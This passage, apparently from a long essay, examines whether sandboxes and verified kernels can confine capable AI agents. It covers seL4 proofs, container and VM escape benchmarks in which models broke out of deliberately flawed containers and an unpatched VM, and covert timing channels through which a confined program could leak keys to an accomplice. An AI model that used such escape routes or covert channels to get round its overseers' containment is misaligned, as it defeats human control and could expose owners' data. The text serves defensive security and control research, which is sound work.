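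s ≈ᵤ t ∧ (p ⇝ u → s ≈ₚ t) ⟹ s′ ≈ᵤ t′

The sign ≈ᵤ means "looks the same to u", and p ⇝ u means the policy lets information flow from p to u. If the policy forbids that flow, p's secrets may differ completely between the two states, but the states must still look the same to u after p has run.

Murray and colleagues assume that all the software above the kernel is malicious once the system has started, and that programs in different partitions are working together. The attackers know the configuration and all the code, including the kernel's, and lack only the contents of the partitions they are trying to spy on. This makes the result stronger than a defence that depends on the program's ignorance, because Murray and colleagues already assume the program knows nearly everything it might work out.

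The proof also eases Lampson's worry that nobody could be sure of finding every channel. This kind of proof doesn't require a complete list of storage channels in advance, because an overlooked channel in the specification would make some step of the proof fail. Murray and colleagues found several channels this way, including one that arises when a program deletes a capability and another partition can see an effect of the deletion. They dealt with these channels without changing the kernel's code, but they had to forbid some of its features between partitions.

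The theorem therefore covers a fairly restricted configuration. The machine has one processor, which runs the partitions in turn on a fixed schedule. Partitions cannot pass capabilities to each other. Programs cannot receive interrupts, the signals a device sends when it needs attention, so they must keep checking the device. No device may use direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof does not cover the fine timing of the hardware.

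### Processors that enforce capabilities

On an ordinary processor, only the kernel handles capabilities. A capability processor handles them in hardware, so a program can set up boundaries inside itself without calling the kernel for each one. The best-known design is CHERI, a research architecture in development since 2010. CHERI keeps a hidden tag for each stretch of memory large enough to hold a capability. Special instructions can copy or weaken a capability and leave the tag in place. If a program writes to that memory as ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working, so a program cannot forge a capability by writing the right number.

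*Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* proves that one version of CHERI can isolate a component from the rest of a system. The proof uses the architecture's full sequential specification, which is detailed enough to boot an operating system. It covers only the specification, and a chip maker could still build a processor that doesn't follow it.

Van Strydonck, Georges and colleagues, in *Proving full-system security properties under multiple attacker models on capability machines*, prove a more general result about a much simpler processor. Each of its capabilities has four parts: a permission, the start and end of a range of memory, and the address it currently points to. A program can narrow the range or weaken the permission, but no instruction reverses either change. An "enter" capability lets its holder jump to a piece of code but not read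 or alter it. The code can access its private data only once it is running, much as Dennis and Van Horn's protected procedures ran with their creator's capabilities.

Their central result is a universal contract, a statement about what any code whatever can do on the machine. It relates two properties of a word w, which is either a number or a capability:

- V(w) means that w is safe for untrusted code to hold. A number is always safe. A capability for reading memory is safe if every location in its range always holds a safe word. An enter capability is safe if jumping through it is safe.
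- E(w) means that w is safe to run. If the processor starts at w and its other registers also hold safe words, the run never breaks any rule that the trusted code has established.

The theorem is then very short:

∀w. V(w) −∗ E(w)

The arrow is a form of "implies" from separation logic, which also tracks memory ownership. The theorem means that code that starts with only safe capabilities stays harmless whatever its instructions are. This is the same object-capability claim, proved for a stated set of machine instructions and checked by a computer. Numbers count as safe because they give no authority over memory, so the theorem does not guarantee that a password stays secret.

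Van Strydonck and colleagues use the contract to prove properties of whole systems. In one example, a small trusted wrapper controls all communication with the machine's devices and counts the reads and writes. Other software gets only enter capabilities for the wrapper. If the next read or write would bring the total to 1,000, the wrapper stops the machine. They prove that the record of everything that has passed between the processor and its devices since the machine started always has fewer than 1,000 entries. They had to examine the wrapper's code to prove this, but the universal contract covers everything else on the machine.

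More wrappers can sit on top of that one. A second lets only positive numbers through to one device, and a third lets only negative numbers through to another. Each has its own proof, which holds even if the software above it is hostile. These behavioural bounds are reliable because the wrappers only count and compare numbers, without having to interpret messages.

### Which assumptions a cleverer program could break

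The table lists what these proofs assume. "No" in the last column means the assumption was already true or false before the program ran.

| Assumption | Proofs that need it | Could a cleverer program make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's code matches the model | EROS | No |
| The processor and memory follow their specification | All | No |
| The boot code, hand-written assembly code and cache handling are correct | seL4 | No |
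| No device changes memory on its own | seL4's information-flow proof, universal contracts | No |
| The system starts with the intended capabilities | All | Only if the program helped to set it up |
| The policy or specification expresses what its owner meant | All | Only if the program helped to write it |
| Trusted components outside the kernel behave correctly | Any system that relies on such a component | Yes, if people have only tested them on some messages |

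The table has no row for timing because these proofs leave timing out rather than assume it is harmless. Murray and colleagues think that nobody can fully remove timing channels from modern commodity hardware, and that the best option is to slow them down.

The universal-contract model excludes DMA, because its devices respond only when a program reads from or writes to them. It also excludes interrupts. Van Strydonck and colleagues also require that the untrusted part of memory contain no capabilities at the start. Otherwise the attacker could be given a capability that bypasses the wrappers, which would make the proof about them useless.

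The hardware assumption is stronger than it looks, because it too has to hold for every program. Some memory chips lose a stored bit when a program rapidly reads the neighbouring cells in a certain pattern. Such a chip may run ordinary software for years without a fault, but the assumption is still false, and the proof fails for any program that uses the pattern. A program doesn't need to be intelligent to use the pattern, but someone or something had to find it.

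The two "only if" entries matter if people ask an AI to help build the system that confines it. A program that chooses its own starting capabilities, or drafts the policy meant to limit it, can influence the premises of the proof. A proof checker would catch a false step, but it doesn't check whether the policy allows more than the owner wanted.

Further proofs can shorten the list of assumptions. Murray and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, which turns the C code into machine instructions, worked correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later proof that compares the machine instructions with the C code directly, so seL4's developers no longer had to trust the compiler. They still assumed that the hardware, boot code, hand-written assembly code and cache handling were correct.

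Each theorem also applies only to a particular version of the kernel on a particular kind of processor. In 2014 seL4 had verified versions for two generations of 32-bit ARM processors. Its Intel version was unverified, and its multiprocessor version was experimental. A few years later the full set of proofs covered ARMv7, but only the proof of functional correctness covered ARMv7 with hypervisor extensions, which help a machine run whole operating systems as guests. The developers have since extended their proofs to RISC-V and to 64-bit Intel and ARM processors, though not every theorem covers every one. Somebody who buys a board with seL4 on it therefore has to check which theorems apply to that exact configuration.

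### How verified systems have held up

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems to protect vehicles against hacking. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the programme from the point of view of seL4's developers. In 2013 DARPA hired professional attackers to test Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

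Engineers then rebuilt its software around seL4. Most of them worked for Boeing and had no training in formal proof. Klein and colleagues explain the general design using a small quadcopter they built to resemble the helicopter. It has one computer for flying and another for the mission, including the camera and the radio link to the ground. On the mission computer, the camera software runs inside a Linux system that the designers assume an attacker already controls. Linux can exchange messages only with a small trusted component that handles encryption. That component passes a command to the flight computer only if the command came from the ground station.

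The helicopter flew again in February 2017 with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus brought in on a USB stick during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some parts of the system, but the aircraft kept operating safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

This is good evidence that the approach works outside a laboratory, because the attacks started from software already on board and the boundaries inside the computer had to contain them. It is weaker evidence about the proofs themselves, because the engineers divided up the software at the same time as they put a verified kernel under it, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Nobody had proved the security of the whole aircraft, either. In the quadcopter example, Klein and colleagues assume that the encryption component is correct and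 that no attacker can guess its keys, and they leave out attempts to jam the radio. The attackers were also people with limited time, so we can't infer from the flight how many of the remaining assumptions would hold against a much more capable attacker.

A study of other verified software gives a better idea of where such a search might succeed. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems that ran across several computers and had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, for example in the layer that connects a system to the network and the disk. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

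The table fits that pattern, since the proofs held for what they covered and the failures came from the assumptions around them. An attacker who knows which part of a system has a proof can save effort by looking for flaws only in the rest, and a more intelligent attacker would presumably do the same.

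## Bugs in sandboxes, and how far intelligence helps to find them

Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs where verified code met unverified code. Today's widely used AI agents run programs on ordinary Linux, macOS or Windows machines, where almost all the code is unverified. The mechanism that confines a program on such a machine is called a sandbox, and critics expect a capable enough program to escape it.

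### What AI agents run in

A program makes a system call to the kernel to do anything it can't do alone, such as open a file. Linux has about 350 system calls. The kernel code that handles them controls the whole machine, so a bug there can let a program do more than the kernel's designers intended. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that code a program can reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox leaves the program running as an ordinary process and has the kernel block certain system calls and access to certain files. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI works this way, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Code uses a similar sandbox when people run it on their own computers.

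A container also gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that much open-source software for AI agents relies on containers. Google's gVisor adds a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary process. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Willison (2026) reports that the Claude.ai website uses gVisor, while Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine.

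A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the designers assume may be hostile. The processor isolates the virtual machine from the host (the real machine), and a program called a virtual machine monitor provides its virtual disks and network cards. Amazon's Firecracker is a monitor with very few features, built for small virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second. *SideKernel* (2026) names E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services for running agents, among Firecracker's users.

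Language runtimes, such as the Java virtual machine or the JavaScript engine V8, can keep several programs apart inside one process. Object-capability languages such as Miller's E depend on a runtime to enforce their rules, so a bug in the runtime can break their guarantees.

### How much code each one trusts

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compared the system calls that reach the host's kernel. An ordinary container can make all but 44 of the about 350 system calls, while gVisor makes at most 68 and Firecracker at most 36.

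Line counts give a rough idea of how much code has to be correct. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk, June 2026) counts about 32.4 million lines of code in Linux, excluding comments and blank lines. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) puts Firecracker itself at about 50,000 lines and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, at 120,000. *Firecracker vs QEMU* (Bunea, 2026) puts QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, at nearly 2 million. The figure for a language runtime comes from *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* by Unikraft, which sells small virtual machines. The seL4 figure, from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, dates from 2009.

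| Sandbox | Main code it relies on | Lines | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | The runtime, and presumably the system beneath it | 47 million | Unikraft |
| System-call filter or container | The host's Linux kernel | 32.4 million | sk |
| Full virtual machine | QEMU and KVM | 2.1 million | Bunea; Agache and colleagues |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Firecracker and KVM | 170,000 | Agache and colleagues |
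| seL4 component | seL4, of which 7,500 lines had a proof | 9,300 | Trustworthy Systems |

These numbers exaggerate some differences. Most of Linux is drivers, and a machine loads only those for its own hardware. The figures for virtual machines leave out the rest of the host's kernel, although Firecracker uses it for scheduling, memory and storage. A useful system also needs drivers and file systems, which seL4 leaves to separate programs.

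Anjali and colleagues also measured how many of the 806,318 lines in the host kernel they tested ran during ordinary work. An unconfined program used 63,163 lines, compared with 77,392 for Firecracker, 90,595 for a container and 91,161 for gVisor. By this measure, all three sandboxes expose more of the kernel than running the program without one.

But a hostile program needn't stick to ordinary work. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs lie in frequently used code. The rest are in code that a program might reach by making unusual requests. A sandbox that allows 36 system calls permits far fewer such requests than one that allows 300, which favours small virtual machines over containers. *SideKernel* leaves open how they compare with the file and system-call rules on macOS, and says the question deserves its own study.

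### Whether a flaw exists and whether a program finds it

A flaw is anything that lets a program exceed its bound, whether a bug in the code or a mistake in the settings. People create flaws when they build and configure the sandbox, and the confined program's intelligence affects only whether it finds and uses them.

Suppose each try at getting out succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. The program fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so its chance of at least one success is

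1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 500 tries, this gives:

- for p = 0.001, a chance of 39.4%
- for p = 0.01, a chance of 99.3%
- for p = 0, no chance, and 500 million tries would not help

A tenfold improvement in skill thus makes an uncertain escape nearly certain. If p is zero because the sandbox has no flaws, more skill doesn't help. But p can also be zero because this particular program isn't good enough to use the flaws there are, and then a better program may get out. An owner who has seen 500 tries fail can't tell these two cases apart, or rule out p = 0.001, since a program with that chance per try fails 500 times in a row 61% of the time.

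Usually nobody knows whether a sandbox has a flaw. If the probability that it has one is q, and p is now the chance per try when it does, the overall chance of getting out is

q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The program's chance of escape never exceeds q, the chance that the sandbox has an exploitable bug, however skilled the program is and however often it tries. If q is 20%, even a perfect attacker has only a 20% chance of escaping. Greater intelligence raises p, the chance that the program finds and exploits a bug if there is one. Proofs and small trusted computing bases reduce q.

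### What models have found so far

In 2025 researchers tested AI agents on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. Marchand and colleagues report that the agents succeeded on 20% of first attempts and found 34 previously unknown flaws.

The numbers were much larger a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports "thousands" of "high-severity" vulnerabilities, and notes that Anthropic had not yet said how many had been validated.

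Selected organizations then ran the model on their own software under Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model found over 10,000 serious security flaws in the first month (VPNCentral, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser.

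Laboratories have an interest in impressive totals, but Mozilla and Cloudflare were reporting on their own code. Their counts are good evidence that widely used, carefully maintained software contains many flaws, and that current models can find them. They don't measure how often a confined program could get out, because most of these flaws, such as the OpenBSD one that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, have nothing to do with a sandbox. Another of Anthropic's examples is more relevant. According to Anti-Abuse, it is a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a language designed to prevent such errors. Firecracker is also written in such a language.

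The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures skill on set tasks instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance was doubling every eight months in some areas. Marchand and colleagues cite its finding that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that would require more than ten years of human experience. AISI later evaluated Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results show that p is rising for attackers in general, but they do not give its value for any particular sandbox.

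Marchand and colleagues, of AISI and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can escape from containers. In each of its 18 tasks, they plant a known flaw in the container's setup and tell the model inside to get out, but not which flaw is there. The model succeeds if it reads a file on the machine outside, which is itself a virtual machine, so an escape does no damage. At first each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

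GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts. (The paper gives both 49% and 56% for Opus 4.5.) They succeeded 40% of the time at the middle of five difficulty levels and never at the two hardest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But the models failed every attempt at the hardest tasks, so attempts by the same model are not independent in that way, and a model that lacks the necessary skill will probably fail again.

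Opus 4.5 succeeded roughly twice as often on hard tasks when told which flaw was present, so finding a flaw was an obstacle separate from using one.

Within two months of the first publication, Mythos Preview had succeeded at least once on every task. However, it had 40 times the token budget, and succeeding at least once in five attempts is an easier standard than an average success rate. Its average, which is a fairer comparison, was about 84%, as it failed 14 of 90 attempts (five at each of 18 tasks).

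In all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the models' own attempts at breaking out. They count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. The formula, however, assumes that a failed try never ends the run. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and fails in a way that ends the run with probability c. Then the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + c), even with unlimited tries. If p is 0.001 and c is 0.01, that is about 9%, compared with 39% for 500 tries with no risk of being stopped. An owner who notices failed attempts and stops the program therefore makes escape much less likely, unless the program is good enough to succeed before it makes a mistake.

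The benchmark can't estimate q, because its builders put a flaw in every container. It also leaves out virtual machines, unknown flaws and any defender who might be watching. During development, though, models found four ways out that the builders had not intended, which is some evidence about q. UK AISI concludes that containers can easily end up with gaps even when security-conscious teams design them.

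Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher at the security company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU virtual machine with no planted flaws, running on his own computer. The model escaped three times, first through recently disclosed flaws, then through disclosed flaws that a full update had not fixed, and finally through previously unknown flaws in the newest version of the software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain such an agent.

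For that machine, q was 1 and p was above zero. One researcher's test on one computer isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and it involved the 2-million-line monitor, not Firecracker. But it does show that keeping an ordinary virtual machine up to date is not enough to make it safe.

### Whether defenders can patch first

Defenders can use the same models. They have the source code, can search it for as long as they like before confining anything, and can fix each flaw they find. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's Bobby Holley, who said that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". The model was much faster than an elite human researcher, but Mozilla had seen no bug that such a researcher couldn't have found.

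Finding a flaw protects a machine only once the fix is installed on it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) studied how five products for running AI-written code keep up with the software they are built on. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary, the makers of Firecracker, of a similar monitor called Cloud Hypervisor, and of the program that starts most containers released fixes on the day of disclosure, even at the 95th percentile of delay. The finder of a flaw usually keeps it secret until the maker has a fix ready, so this result shows that makers seldom leave a publicly announced flaw open, but not how long they knew about it beforehand.

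The long delays came from the products built on the sandboxing software. One, Arrakis, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, during which 12 newer versions came out, and had left one published flaw unfixed for at least 90 days. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same version of Firecracker for 399 days, and for at least 44 of those days it had a published flaw that could let a confined program escape. The product built on gVisor had no such delay because it always used the newest version.

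gVisor's makers had another habit that affects anyone who doesn't update automatically. They released fixes between 165 and 458 days before the flaws received public identification numbers. Customers who update continuously had protection early. Customers who wait for a security announcement could have spent more than a year with a flaw whose fix was already public, where an attentive reader of the code might notice it. Similarly, some of the flaws in the second Trail of Bits escape were ones that nobody had classified as security bugs.

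Finding flaws faster can also lengthen the delay in fixing them. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model.

Even with instant updates, defenders must deal with every flaw that the program could use, because it needs only one to escape. Suppose a sandbox has 100 flaws and the defenders fix 95. If the confined program has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the remaining five, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Fixing 99 would reduce this to 10%.

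The 10% in the example may be far too high if defenders search with the same model that they are going to confine, and search longer, because the flaws they miss will mostly be ones that this model finds hard. But the confined program has the advantage when it is better at finding flaws than anything its keepers have searched with, as happens whenever a laboratory first runs a new and stronger model. The laboratory could ask the new model to inspect its own sandbox, but it would then be relying on the model to report every flaw it found. So the reply that defenders can patch first is strongest for models that are no longer the most capable, and it can't provide a guarantee that holds however intelligent the program is.

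### Whether the supply of bugs runs down

Holley is right that any fixed piece of software has a finite number of bugs. Each good fix removes one, so a long enough search should find fewer and fewer. The Firefox results don't yet show such a decline. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's own account that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security bugs. Mythos Preview then found 271, about twelve times as many, in the same browser two versions later. Opus 4.6 had evidently missed many bugs in the time it had.

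This comparison is an imperfect test, because the code changed between the two searches and nobody has shown that the searches were equally thorough. A better test would run one model repeatedly on unchanged code until it found nothing more, then give the same code to a stronger model. If the stronger model also found very little, the supply of bugs would be running out. Until somebody does this, the jump from 22 to 271 is a reason to distrust any claim that software is free of bugs because the best current model finds none.

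Most software also keeps changing. sk found that Linux had grown by about 563,000 lines, including comments and blank lines, between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2, even though the developers were also removing old code. Much of the growth was in drivers that a given sandbox host would never load, but the kernel as a whole keeps changing, so defenders can't finish checking it. Firecracker's developers have an easier task because they leave features out on purpose.

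seL4's developers went further, and proved that whole classes of bug are absent. seL4's *Fact Sheet* claims no violation of a verified property since 2009, and says that no change to the code goes in until the proofs cover it. This is the developers' own record, and it extends only as far as the proofs do. Within that limit, it doesn't depend on whether the defenders' search was more skilful than the attacker's.

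Marchand and colleagues report that, for everyone else, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove further rights. Two layers help most if they fail independently, and a flaw is harder to exploit if the program must first escape the container to reach it.

Owners can also limit what a program could reach if it got out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Anthropic thinks better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing because Anthropic gives its agents more access. By 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. As one precaution, it keeps passwords and keys out of the sandbox,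 so that a program inside has none to leak.

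## Covert channels and authority that can be copied as data

A sandbox with no exploitable bugs can still leak data. A program that stays within its rights may signal through how long its work takes or how busy it keeps the machine. Signals of this kind made Lampson doubt that anyone could list every channel, and capability designers mostly leave them out of their claims. A leak matters more when the leaked string is itself a right that anyone who knows it can use.

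### Why the claim covers only overt confinement

Miller and Shapiro claim to solve only the "overt subset" of Lampson's problem. An effect is overt if it travels by a route the system's rules describe, which in their model means a message sent along a reference. They explain in a footnote that models, specifications and correct programs deal only with overt causation. One can use their model to determine which messages a calculator can send, but not to prove anything about how long it takes to answer, because the model has no clock.

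Processors have the same gap, because a chip's instruction set, the published description of what each instruction does, leaves out most of the machinery that makes the chip fast. Buckley, Sison and colleagues explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) that this omission is intentional, so that programs can run on different chips and manufacturers stay free to improve them. A processor can therefore follow its specification exactly, as the kernel proofs assume it does, and still leak secrets through timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that seL4's verification does not model time and so supports no claim about timing channels.

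Suppose Max, who wrote Cassie's calculator, also has a second program running on her machine. The calculator has no reference to that program, so it cannot send it a message directly. But it can vary how much it uses the processor, and Max's program can detect the changes. Overt confinement therefore assures Cassie that the calculator cannot alter her files or call Max's program, but not that her accounts will stay secret.

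Information can also leak into the box through a side channel. The sender in a covert channel cooperates, as the calculator does here, but the sender in a side channel is a victim whose normal operation reveals information, and the confined program may be the one observing it.

### How shared hardware carries a message

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, and predicts what a program will do next from what the program did before. These shortcuts change how fast a program runs without changing its results. If two programs take turns on one processor, each starts with the cache as the other left it. A program whose data is no longer in the cache runs slightly slower, and by measuring the delay it can learn something about what the other program did.

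The Spectre attacks made covert channels more serious. *BLACKOUT* (2025) explains that these attacks reach secrets the program has no right to read, then leak them through timing. The attack happens while the processor is speculatively executing instructions, so the code that sends the secret may be non-malicious code that its owner trusts.

People have known for decades that these channels can be fast. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the Orange Book, the US government's guide to evaluating secure systems, suggested treating 100 bits a second as a high rate because many terminals ran at that speed. He adds that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits a second and are nearly unavoidable. Two early remedies slowed these channels without closing them. One, called fuzzy time, made the system's clock slightly and randomly wrong. The other added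 a delay to every system call, and a long enough delay could bring the rate as low as the owner liked, but it also slowed the machine.

### Time protection and what it costs

Operating systems have long had memory protection, which stops programs from reading and writing each other's memory. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed an equivalent for timing and built it into an experimental version of seL4. They group programs into domains that must not learn about each other, and then remove what the domains share:

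1. When the processor switches domains, the kernel resets the small caches and the guessing machinery inside the processor core.
2. The kernel divides the larger caches, so that each domain has a part that no other domain uses.
3. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code leaves traces in the cache too.
4. The kernel loads the few pieces of data that the copies still share before every switch, so that the next domain always finds them in the same state.
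5. The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain. Otherwise the length of the reset would reveal how much data the last domain had changed.
6. While a domain runs, only its own devices can interrupt it.

Whether the kernel can divide a cache depends on the cache's layout. A cache of size S, with w places where each piece of data can go, has S/(wP) separable parts, where P is the size of a memory page. The Intel chip that Ge and colleagues tested has a 256 KiB second-level cache with 8 places for each piece of data. With 4 KiB pages, this cache has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 parts. The chip's 32 KiB first-level data cache has only one part, so the kernel has to reset it instead of dividing it.

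They measured each channel by how much a receiver with unlimited computing power could learn from one signal. Two programs that shared a kernel could pass 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. Time protection reduced the 0.79 bits to 0.0006. A spy program on another core could also observe a decryption program's cache use, the timing of which depended on the secret key. After the kernel divided the cache, the spy program could no longer detect any of this activity.

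The costs are modest:

| | Intel chip | Arm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Switching domains, no protection | 0.18 to 0.5 µs | 0.7 to 1.6 µs |
| Switching domains, time protection | 30 µs | 27 to 31 µs |
| Switching domains, resetting every cache | 271 µs | 414 µs |
| Effect on test programs given half the cache | 0.1% to 5.5% slower | 0.3% slower to 2.0% faster |

A switch takes far longer than before, but it happens only about every 10 milliseconds. The last row comes from a few programs that Ge and colleagues chose as the most and least affected by dividing the cache. One ran faster because a hostile program running alongside it could no longer push its data out of the cache.

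The protection does not stop programs on different cores from signalling by competing for the connection to memory, so Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs at a time when such leaks matter. On the Intel chip, one cache channel also still carried about 0.05 bits per signal, probably because the kernel cannot reset the hardware that fetches data in advance.

They regard anything below a thousandth of a bit as closed or negligible. But if each round still takes 2 milliseconds, 0.0006 bits per round comes to 0.3 bits a second, and a sender with ideal coding could pass a 128-bit key in about seven minutes. That leak is also larger than sampling noise would normally explain, since their test put the limit for noise at 0.0001 bits. The measurement allows for a receiver of unlimited ability, but it covers only the sender they wrote, and they say that a more complicated code could have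 got more through the unprotected channel. A cleverer sender might therefore do better than the figures suggest. Removing what the domains share avoids this problem, because no coding scheme helps if the hardware keeps no trace of the sender.

It is difficult to prove that the kernel has removed everything that domains share, because nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly what the processor does. Buckley and colleagues avoid this problem by reasoning about every memory location that a domain might touch. If those locations all lie within the domain's own part, the order in which it uses them doesn't affect other domains. They show that a system has time protection if a model of it tracks these locations correctly, the model is secure and the hardware meets a stated list of requirements. The result covers only a single core and domains that never communicate, and it excludes channels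 through heat, power use and sound. In 2023 they had not finished connecting it to seL4's existing proofs.

Mainstream chips do not meet the hardware requirements. Buckley and colleagues report that x86 and Arm processors hold some state that no instruction can reset. Other researchers added an instruction called fence.t to a simple, open RISC-V processor. It resets all such state there and added 0.4% to the chip's circuitry. For a faster and more complicated processor, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, report full protection of the core with a 1.0% loss in performance. A finished proof on such a chip would hold however intelligent the confined program is, because its premises would concern only the kernel and the chip.

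### Flaws in the hardware people actually use

Most AI agents run on mainstream chips, where researchers keep finding new leaks. In September 2026 a group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a new form of Spectre. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists web browsers, language runtimes and the operating-system kernel among its targets. According to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*, the attack leaks 5.7 kilobytes a second on one Intel design and 5.4 on another, and the researchers used it to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password from Linux.

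Bada (2026) reports in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that two MIT researchers bypassed the defences Intel and AMD had added against Spectre and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. The Hacker News (2026) describes three more flaws in *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, which could expose data across processes inside a virtual machine.

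Data can leak without a flaw in the chip. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measured a timing channel through storage shared by supposedly separate containers and virtual machines. gVisor made the timing noisier, but the receiver still misread fewer than 2% of the bits.

Three other attacks from this period broke the encrypted virtual machines that AMD designed to keep even the owner of the host from reading a customer's data:

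- StackWarp recovered a private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD released its main fixes in July and October 2025.
- Fabricked let a malicious host read and change protected memory in every attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. ETH Zurich reported it to AMD in August 2025.
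- *SKYFALL* extracted the state of protected virtual machines, as well as some of the processor's own internal code.

All three require privileged control of the host, so they would not help an ordinary program escape confinement. They matter if the program has already taken over the host, or if the customer wants to keep the host's owner out.

### A leaked bit and a leaked key

How much a program can gain from a leak depends on how the system represents rights. In an object-capability system, a program can use an object only if the kernel or language runtime has recorded that it holds a reference. A program that reads another program's entire C-list through a side channel gets a list of the references that program holds, but it can't use them, because the bits it copies into its own memory are only numbers. To gain a right, it would need a flaw that let it write to the kernel's records.

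Other systems represent a right as a string of bits. Whoever knows the string can use the object, so a program can pass on a right wherever it can pass on data. Miller and colleagues call these password capability systems and cite the research operating system Amoeba. They argue that the belief that capabilities cannot confine anything comes largely from confusing the two designs. Boebert's attack, for instance, does work on a system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. They add that the designers of some password systems have found ways around the problem.

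Passwords, access tokens and secret keys are all data, so access to them is what Miller and Shapiro call "knowledge limited". If they are also what a service checks before it acts, a limit on authority is only as good as the limit on information:

- With object capabilities, B can use an object only if B holds a reference to it, and a covert message adds nothing to what B holds.
- With passwords, B can use an object as soon as B knows the string, and a covert message can add that string to what B knows.

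With a covert channel, the arrangement-only bound therefore still holds for permissions but holds only partly for authority. Suppose a confined program holds a capability to Cassie's accounts and can exchange signals with an accomplice outside. The accomplice can ask a question, and the program can look up the answer and signal it back. The accomplice then has authority to read the accounts without permission to do so, like the second program in the Unix password file example. The confined program can likewise gain authority through a right that the accomplice holds.

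This borrowed authority is weaker than a leaked key. Each use needs the holder's cooperation and is limited by the speed of the channel, and Cassie can end it by stopping the program or switching off its access. A leaked key works at full speed from anywhere, even after Cassie deletes the program that leaked it.

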